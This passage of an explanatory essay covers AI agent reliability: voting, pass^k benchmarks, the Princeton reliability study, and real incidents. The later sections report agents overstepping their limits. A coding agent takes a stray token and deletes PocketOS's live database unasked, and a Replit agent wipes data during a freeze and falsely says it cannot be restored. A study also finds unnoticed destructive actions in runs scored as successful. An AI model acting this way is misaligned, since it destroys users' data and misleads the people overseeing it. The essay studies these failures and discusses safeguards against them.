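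When the model is wrong more than half the time on a step, voting makes the result worse. Suppose an agent is right 99.9% of the time on every step of a million-step task except one. On that step it is right only 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are all the same:

| Lead needed (k) | All ordinary steps right | Unusual step right | Flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0% | 40% | almost 0% |
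| 2 | 37% | 31% | 11% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 23% | 23% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Voting removes rare wrong outputs on the ordinary steps. On the rare input, it raises the chance of error from 60% to near certainty as the required lead grows. Raising the required lead above three only lowers the chance of a flawless run. A developer would probably not anticipate this, because a random sample of 10,000 steps has only a 1% chance of including the rare input.

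Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, or using different models, so that the votes share fewer causes of error. This should help if an error comes from how the prompt happens to be worded, but it won't help if the step is difficult in a way that produces the same mistake in every vote.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In N-version programming, software engineers try to make errors independent by having several teams write the same program separately from one specification. The system then uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

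Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million.

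Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Their counts also show how well a vote among three programs would have worked. The average program failed 702 of the million tests. In a trio chosen at random, at least two programs would have failed together on about 37 tests, compared with about one if failures were independent. Voting would still have cut failures by a factor of about 19, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600.

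Several of the shared mistakes involved unusual inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The programmers made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied each other.

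Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications, and their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. In a later analysis of the same programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small changes in how people develop software would do little to prevent shared failures. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models can write extra versions cheaply, which makes the question practical again. Versions from one model may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did, since the same weights produce every version.

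### Errors that lead to further errors

The voting formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning. Each model had a list of common words, each paired with a number. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

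To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. It may occur because language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Larger models lost less accuracy with long histories, but errors in those histories still made them less accurate.

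Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first error. It matters when a task can still succeed after a few mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error per step, which rises to 10% after its first error. Over 100 steps, it has the same 37% chance of making no errors as an agent that stays at 1%. But it makes 4.3 errors on average instead of one, so people reviewing its work will find long error-free runs and runs with many errors.

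Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Models without this reasoning did better when shown only the most recent turns, while majority voting helped only slightly. MAKER's agents see only the previous move and the current position, so they have almost no history of errors to imitate.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which agents break down on more realistic work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by adding subtasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, success fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases.

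If every subtask had the same independent chance of failure, success would fall fastest at the beginning. The later drop therefore suggests that failure becomes more likely as subtasks accumulate, although the added subtasks may have been harder. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types, and its labels agreed well with a human reviewer's in a check of 40 failures. Planning mistakes and forgotten instructions were major causes. Another type was the accumulation of earlier errors. In one example, an agent builds a database table that wrongly includes deleted records and then uses it in all its later analyses. Voting on the later steps wouldn't help, since each could be correct given the faulty table.

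Both studies tested models from 2025, so they don't show whether newer models still make more errors after seeing their own mistakes. The results for reasoning models are a good reason to expect less of this self-conditioning, but an agent can still build on a mistake without imitating it.

### Checking each step

A system can also test each answer against a rule instead of checking whether other answers agree with it. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days, using Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. It contains about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. If the agents had accepted theorems using a method that was right 99.9% of the time, about 30 would have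 been wrong, and any of these could have invalidated the results that depended on it.

With a reliable check, an agent can keep trying until one attempt passes, so the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one. On the step with p = 0.4, ten independent attempts give a 99.4% chance of success, whereas voting with a required lead of ten gives 1.7%. If the agent never finds a right answer, it gets stuck but doesn't pass on a wrong one.

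As with proofs about software, someone has to check that each statement is the right one, so the agents reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that one agent approved a lemma by argument, and another then found a counterexample by calculating a case. Such mistakes waste effort, but they can't make the final theorem false if its statement is right and the whole proof passes Lean's check. A separate program confirmed that the final theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

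The run also provides some evidence of how a 2026 model handles long tasks. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and, as Columbia DAPLab (2026) reports, duplicated each other's work. The agents succeeded after they began using a shared graph of the dependencies between theorems. In one published excerpt, an agent withdrew its approval of a false lemma after another agent objected. Anthropic selected the excerpts with the model's help, so they don't show how often agents corrected themselves.

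Computer checking may also find errors that human readers missed. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who reviewed the Fermat proof, told Anthropic that he expects such techniques to lead to tools for finding errors in published mathematics. These tools would be especially useful for very long proofs, such as the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra. According to Scientific American, that proof is 10,000 to 15,000 pages long and was written by more than 100 people.

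The checker is also a program, and it can fail on rare inputs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function should return nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. This contradiction made it possible to "prove" any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. The false proof worked only because it relied on compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions, and two external checkers also accepted it.

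A check can replace voting only if someone can write down what counts as a correct step and a program can apply that rule before the step does harm. The Towers of Hanoi meets both conditions, and a few lines of code would have rejected the wrong move at step 10,241. But a few more lines would solve the puzzle without a language model, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Checking is more valuable for proofs because they are much harder to find than to check.

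Many other tasks allow only partial checks. A program can confirm that accounts balance, but not that every payment was justified. It can run an agent's code on test inputs, but not on every input that users will supply. It can check whether an agent filled in a refund form correctly, but not whether the agent understood what the customer wanted.

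## Customer-service agents given the same task many times

An airline's customer-service agent gets the same kind of request from many customers and has one attempt at each. Its average success rate doesn't show whether it always fails on a few kinds of request or occasionally fails on every kind. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) ran the same tasks repeatedly to find out, and introduced a measure called pass^k.

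### A simulated shop and a simulated airline

In τ-bench (tau stands for "tool-agent-user"), a language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, and a written policy it must follow. The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the water bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its replies.

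Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that only one final database state is correct, which lets a program do the scoring. An agent can still pass while breaking a rule, for example by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

The best agent in 2024 used GPT-4o and succeeded on about 61% of attempts in the shop and 35% at the airline. Yao and colleagues read 40 of its failed shop conversations and attributed four to faulty scripts. In more than half of the other 36, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the shop's rules, and in the rest it handled only part of the request.

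Removing the policy from the agent's instructions lowered its success rate by only four points in the shop, but from 33% to 11% at the airline. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so the agent could often guess them, but it couldn't guess the airline's baggage allowance, which depends on the cabin and the customer's membership level.

### Why the average is not enough to calculate pass^k

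pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because they can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. A customer can't do that with a cancelled flight.

If the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, then:

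pass^k = the average of pᵢ^k over all tasks

The ordinary success rate is pass^1, the average of the pᵢ. Raising that average to the power k gives the right answer only if every task is equally hard for the agent. These three invented agents all succeed 90% of the time on average:

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 81% | 43% | 0.003% |
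| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 82% | 58% | 50% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For the second agent, pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^8, or about 58%, whereas 0.9^8 is about 43%. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails. For k = 2, the gap between pass^2 and the squared average is exactly the variance of the success rates across tasks, here 0.82 − 0.81 = 0.01.

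If every task comes up equally often, all three agents fail ten customers in a hundred, so a company should expect the same number of failures from each, whatever its pass^k. Pass^k helps show whether those failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request that the company could send to human staff.

GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%, which a company could hardly accept. Yao and colleagues present this as a sign of inconsistency. The agent was inconsistent on many tasks, but its failures were concentrated in others. If it had succeeded at its average rate of 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%.

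To estimate pass^k, testers run each task at least k times and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the success rate would give 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average.

Repeated runs in τ-bench differ mainly because the simulated customer words its messages differently. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1. A low pass^8 score can therefore come from small changes in the input as well as from rare outputs to a fixed input.

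### Newer benchmarks and their scores

Researchers have since extended τ-bench. τ²-bench added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent has to talk them through repairs to their phones. τ³-bench added banking and voice calls, according to *SEATauBench* (2026), which translates the tasks into Southeast Asian languages. τ-trait gives the customers different personalities and, according to *CAST* (2026), has 218 tasks in four areas.

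*E-Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark, requires agents to make exact changes in software products and gives no credit for partial success. The best model, Kimi-K3, had an average success rate of 73.8%. It succeeded in all three attempts on 58.8% of tasks (its pass^3), failed all three on 12.4% (a pass@3 of 87.6%) and had mixed results on 28.8%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded in all three attempts on about 40% of them and failed all three on only 2%. GPT-5.5 had a pass^3 of 57.6%.

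Faulty tasks can distort these figures. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that nobody can solve and tasks with more than one right ending. An agent fails an impossible task every time, which lowers its score but makes it look perfectly consistent. A reliable agent looks inconsistent when a task has two acceptable endings but the program accepts only one. The customers are also imperfect, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

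### How the Princeton study tested 15 models

The most detailed study of such agents is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require agents to browse the web, read files and combine what they find. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, from which they excluded 24 of the 50 tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, some of the excluded tasks had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, for example by including cancellations that the policy forbids.

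According to the paper, the researchers ran each task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. They then changed the conditions in three tests. In the first, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In the second, tools failed at random. In the third, the tools worked but used different formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" or "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number". After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. They also had GPT-4o check the conversations for broken rules.

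### Consistency across runs

The study scores a task's outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed, so an agent can score well by failing consistently. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, succeeded in only 20.5% of airline runs but had an outcome consistency of 0.761, not far below GPT-5.5's 0.829.

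It is possible to recover pass^2 from these scores. If two runs of the same task disagree, one of them succeeded, so pass^2 equals the average success rate minus half the chance of a disagreement. The figures for the table come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the matching pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and Princeton's *Provider* page for Google:

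| Model | Average success | Tasks with mixed results | Average squared | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 7 of 26 | 4% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 10 of 26 | 52% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 6 of 26 | 36% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 6 of 26 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 5 of 26 | 63% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 4 of 26 | 65% | 76% |

Every model's pass^2 is higher than the square of its average success rate, so the failures are concentrated in some tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks and failed every time on two or three, so its pass^3 was 69% or 73%. Its average success rate was almost four times Claude 3 Haiku's, but it still had mixed results on five tasks, compared with Haiku's seven. Models can also rank differently on pass^2 than on average success. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in one fewer run than Gemini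 3.1 Pro but had a slightly higher pass^2, although a difference that small could be chance.

These numbers fit three runs per task rather than the five in the paper. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With so few runs, the consistency score is too high. Three runs can't split evenly, so a task on which the agent has a 50% chance of success gets an average score of 0.33 instead of 0.

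Earlier scores from the study have the opposite problem. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula gave a task zero if even one run differed from the others, so those scores show the share of tasks on which every run agreed. In one set of airline results with five runs per task, all five runs agreed on 8 to 20 of the 26 tasks, depending on the model.

Agents were less consistent on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. The score covers outcomes, the agent's actions, and its use of time and money. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

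### Paraphrases and tool faults

Each robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 on paraphrased airline requests, which means its success rate fell from 60.3% to about 52.6%, a drop equal to two of the 26 tasks. Paraphrasing did not lower GPT-5.5's success rate.

Across both benchmarks, the 15 models scored between 0.76 and 0.96 on paraphrases. Most scored close to 1 on tool faults and changed formats, though a few fell to just above 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with a reworded question. Paraphrase scores were lower on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, compared with 0.83 on the airline tasks. An airline agent has few tools, so it will probably make the same calls however the customer phrases a request. An agent on the open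 web can run a completely different search if it reads the question slightly differently.

The fault test was milder than it sounds, which may explain much of the contrast. Each tool call had a 0.2 probability of a fault. Most were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections, and the other 10% were truncated, malformed or empty replies. But the pseudocode in the appendix retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees any problem, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore:

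0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2%

An agent that makes ten calls has about a 19% chance of encountering a fault. Only about two calls in a thousand return a truncated, malformed or empty reply. These replies are arguably the most dangerous faults, because an agent can take an empty reply to mean that no booking exists. The test has only 26 tasks, so it can hardly measure how agents handle such replies.

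### Confidence and broken rules

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and suggest that developers may have trained for it. But some of the improvement follows automatically from higher accuracy, because an agent that reported 100% confidence after every task would have a calibration score equal to its success rate. On the airline tasks, Google's models come close to this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 59.0% and a calibration score of 0.60, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 80.8% and 0.81. GPT-5.5 had a calibration score of 0.89, higher than its success rate of 79.5% alone would explain.

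A company can use an agent's confidence to decide which conversations to check only if the agent is less confident when it fails. The study measures this as the chance that a successful run has higher confidence than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. On GAIA, scores on this measure had hardly improved across model generations, and some of the newest models did worse.

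Newer models broke far fewer rules. GPT-4o flagged at least one violation in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's airline conversations, but in only 5% of GPT-5.2's and 6% of GPT-5.5's. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Each violation has a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6, so at least one must have had a weight of 1.

Rabanser and colleagues leave violations out of their overall reliability score, and GPT-5.5's results show why. The agent broke a rule in about one conversation in 16, but its safety score, which is based on the frequency of violations multiplied by their severity, was 0.96. Including safety as a fourth equal part of the overall score would have raised it from 0.89 to 0.90. The researchers propose treating safety as a separate limit that an agent has to meet.

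The study is too small to measure violations that occur once in thousands of conversations with much accuracy. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 78 conversations. If an agent broke no rules on any of the 26 airline tasks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 11.5% on its violation rate for new tasks of the same kind. Adding new tasks helps more than repeating the same ones, but even all 165 GAIA tasks without a violation would lower the bound only to 1.8%.

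The judge, GPT-4o, also makes mistakes. If it wrongly reported a violation in one clean conversation in 50, a perfect agent would appear to break a rule in one or two of its 78 conversations. The judge could also miss real violations. The researchers list their reliance on it as a limitation, along with the fact that their changes to tool formats cover only some of those that agents meet in practice. They also left out deliberate attacks. The results are therefore better evidence about everyday variation than about severe harm in real use, such as the loss of a company's database.

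### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues hold that reliability needs separate measurement as long as agents are imperfect. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and well calibrated if its stated confidence is 100%. But they say current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents improve. In the meantime, they argue, it matters whether an agent's failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, which developers can study and guard against.

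The reply is right, even for very accurate agents. If an agent's average success rate is 99%, its outcome consistency is at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or about 0.96, which looks excellent. But its pass^100 could be anywhere from 37%, if the failures are spread evenly across tasks, to 99%, if they all fall on one task in a hundred. High accuracy therefore guarantees consistency over a few attempts, but not over the many attempts a busy service makes.

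The evidence that reliability has lagged behind capability is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate model has an average success rate of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable has 74.6% and 0.87. The reliability score had much less room to rise, partly because a weak agent gets credit for failing consistently. Between these two models, the gap to a perfect score shrank by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. On the airline tasks, reliability improved along with accuracy. The GAIA results support the paper's claim better, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than the models they replaced.

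The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The results don't include Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers had not yet tested, or later models such as GPT-6 Astra. If newer models succeed almost every time on the 26 airline tasks, three or five runs per task will be too few to distinguish an agent that fails once in 100 attempts from one that fails once in 10,000.

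## The agent that deleted a company's database

The agents that broke an airline's rules in benchmarks were working in a simulated database, but on Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted a real database belonging to PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

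### From a routine task to a deleted database

Nearly all the public detail about the agent's actions comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posted an account on X the next day. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

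To do this, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every command in Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The agent sent one deletion command, and the API ran it without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

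The volume held both PocketOS's live data and Railway's backups of it. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Where the accounts differ

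Reports differ on the date because Crane's post appeared on Saturday and described events of "yesterday". Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would mean it happened on Saturday. But Crane calls April 23 the day before the incident, which puts it on April 24, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date.

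The accounts also differ on how much data PocketOS got back. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is back "with all their data". The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* instead reports that a three-month gap remained. That gap matches the loss Crane described in his first post, before the recovery, so a full or nearly full recovery seems more likely.

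Crane and Railway disagree about the backups and the token. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on screen. Crane also says that Railway's tokens can't be limited to one environment or one kind of command. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single environment, but concedes that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. A token limited to one environment might not have helped. PocketOS presumably used its token to manage its live domains, so it would have needed one for the live environment, and that token could still have deleted the live volume.

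Anysphere's account of the incident is missing. Crane quotes Cursor documentation that describes guardrails against commands that could destroy a live system, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about why the guardrails didn't work.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this reply. An explanation that a language model writes after the event may not describe what led to the command. The rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks changes to code) unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose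 but not its wording.

### A combination nobody had listed

The loss required at least six conditions: the credentials did not match, the agent responded by deleting storage, a token was in a file the agent could read, that token worked for more than managing domains, the API deleted data immediately, and the backups were deleted along with the volume. Each is unremarkable. Abdelwahab notes, for example, that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out commands immediately.

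The last four conditions were permanent features of the setup, so only the first two varied between runs. If credentials are mismatched in one run in 100, and the agent responds to one in 1,000 of those mismatches by deleting the live volume, the risk is 1 in 100,000 per run. An engineer who gave each of the six conditions a 10% chance and multiplied them would get one in a million, a tenth of that risk.

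No one was in a good position to see all the conditions together. Railway knew what the token could do but not where PocketOS kept it. PocketOS had the file containing the token but didn't know how much access it gave. A test in a clean environment, with no stray tokens, would have left out one of the conditions that mattered.

### Weighing severity with frequency

A failure that occurs in one run in 100,000 hardly affects an agent's success rate, but it can still be the most expensive kind of failure. If it costs a million dollars, it adds $1,000,000 / 100,000 = $10 to the expected cost of every run. Here it is alongside two more common failures, with invented figures:

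| Failure | Frequency | Cost each time | Expected cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code that a test catches | 1 in 20 | $20 | $1 |
| Faulty code that reaches customers | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $2 |
| Loss of the live database | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10 |

About one failure in 5,100 is a lost database, but those losses make up 77% of the expected cost. Eliminating every failure in the top row would raise the agent's success rate from 94.9% to 99.9% but lower the expected cost only from $13 to $12.

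Nobody can measure the bottom row with an ordinary test. After 1,000 runs without a lost database, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, for an expected cost of $3,000 per run. An average also understates the risk to a small company. One that does 1,000 runs a year has about a 1% chance each year of losing a million dollars, which might bankrupt it. A toolmaker with 10,000 such customers should expect about 100 of these losses a year.

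Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services argues in *It's time to be right* (2026) that the defects agents produce will limit their usefulness more than any lack of capability. He wants benchmarks to record how serious each failure is as well as whether the agent passed. He thinks agents with rare but serious defects are useful mainly to experts who can review their work, but an expert at PocketOS would have had nine seconds to intervene.

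### The agent or the permissions?

One view is that the agent was to blame. It had instructions not to guess, and when it lacked the access it needed, it could have stopped and asked. Instead it searched for another credential and used it on a system it had not checked. A human contractor who did this would probably lose the job, even if someone else had left the credential unsecured.

Others blame the access the agent had. The token had power over the whole account, the API deleted live data without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. A thief with the token, or an employee who pasted the wrong volume number into a script, could have done the same damage. Crane blames Railway more than Cursor, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Some people on X blamed PocketOS for giving an agent so much access. Crane answered,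 "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

The agent attempted the deletion because of a guess, and the permissions allowed it to succeed. The permissions are the better place to start on prevention, because Railway can protect every customer by changing its API once, whereas nobody knows how to train a model never to make such a guess. But the AI also mattered, because weak permissions that were tolerable with scripts are more dangerous with agents. A deployment script sends only the commands that someone wrote into it, so it will not use a token that happens to be in another file. An agent composes new commands when something blocks it, and across many runs it will try routes that no programmer considered.

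In an earlier case, in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze when it was supposed to change nothing. No stray token was involved. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back, which was false. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

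Such incidents still happen with newer models. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. We can't tell from news reports whether agents now do this more or less often per run, because nobody publishes how many runs end without an incident.

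### Harm on the way to a passing result

People notice a database deletion because the service stops. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in runs that seemed to go well. They collected 2,518 agent runs from three benchmarks: 1,851 of terminal tasks, 565 of repairs to real software and 102 of biological data analysis. The agents in the terminal and software runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

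Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any solution. Two AI judges then classified the mistakes. All the runs, including successful ones, were also audited separately for unsafe actions.

The audit found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 successful runs included an irreversible, destructive action. The study's other counts imply about 1,150 successful runs, so that is between 1 in 400 and 1 in 80. In one run with such an action, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark recorded a success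 because it checked only whether the agent had completed the task.

These figures are rough. A simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, but according to the study's description of its method, the audit also used a keyword search to select candidates, so it may have missed some too. The rate also doesn't apply directly to live systems. Deleting installed software from a test machine may do no harm, while a company's own system may have more worth protecting and more safeguards against deletion.

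The study also gives reasons not to rely on agents to notice the damage. After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message, which a successful deletion doesn't produce.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in the record of a run. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts at each terminal task raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. This is useful for writing code in a disposable environment, but on a live database each attempt could delete data, and choosing the best one afterwards wouldn't restore it. The researchers suggest that such a model could eventually flag mistakes during a run. The six large models they tested as judges located the first mistake in fewer than a third of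 the failed software and terminal runs.

### Limiting damage without predicting the cause

Limiting damage takes much less information than checking whether each step of a proof is valid. If a token can't delete volumes, a delete command sent with it will fail, whether the command came from mismatched credentials, a misread instruction or a thief.

Narrow permissions restrict each token to certain commands and certain parts of a system. Staff have to create and replace more tokens, which takes time, and agents stop more often for lack of access. That creates pressure to issue a broad token "just for now", and an agent that finds one can bypass the limits on all the narrow ones. PocketOS's agent began its search after running into an access problem, so tighter permissions could prompt more searches of this kind. Companies therefore also have to keep powerful tokens out of files that agents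 can read. Even then, an agent with permission to edit bookings can fill them with wrong dates.

Making actions reversible reduces the cost of a mistake without making it less likely. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, and after the incident the company extended this delay to its API. If the chance to undo a deletion lowers the loss in the earlier example from $1,000,000 to $10,000, the expected cost per run falls from $10 to 10 cents. The provider has to store the data for two more days, and customers who need to erase something immediately, such as leaked personal records, need another way to do it. The delay also helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, which won't happen if an agent deletes an archive on Friday evening and nobody opens it until Monday. Restoring a volume also can't undo a payment or an email.

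Backups have to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work, ideally with a different account or provider, as SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) recommends. Otherwise one command can delete both the data and the backups. Separate copies cost money, and staff have to practise restoring them. They also lack any data added since they were made, and PocketOS's own backup was missing three months of bookings. With daily backups, the average loss would be about 12 hours of data. If an agent corrupts records gradually, new backups will contain the corrupted data, so companies also need to keep older copies.

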